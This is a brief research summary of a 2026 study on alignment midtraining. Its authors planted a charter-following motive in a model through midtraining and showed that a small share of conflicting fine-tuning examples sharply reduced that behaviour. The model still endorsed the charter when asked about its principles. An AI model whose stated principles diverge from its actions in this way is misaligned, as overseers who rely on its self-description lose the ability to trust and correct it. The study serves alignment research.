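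Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when fine-tuning works against a planted motive. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following the rules of a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. In one experiment, they midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies give the same answer, so nothing contradicted the planted motive. In test cases where the policies differ, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

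Replacing 164 of those examples (2%) with ones where the cheapest crew was the right answer cut this to 13%. The planted text still had some effect, because in ordinary conversation the model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would therefore have missed the change.

The researchers also tested two rules that appeared in the planted text but never in the fine-tuning examples. The model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model midtrained on unrelated text. Part of that gain came from worked examples in the planted documents, since it shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with general descriptions of the same rules.
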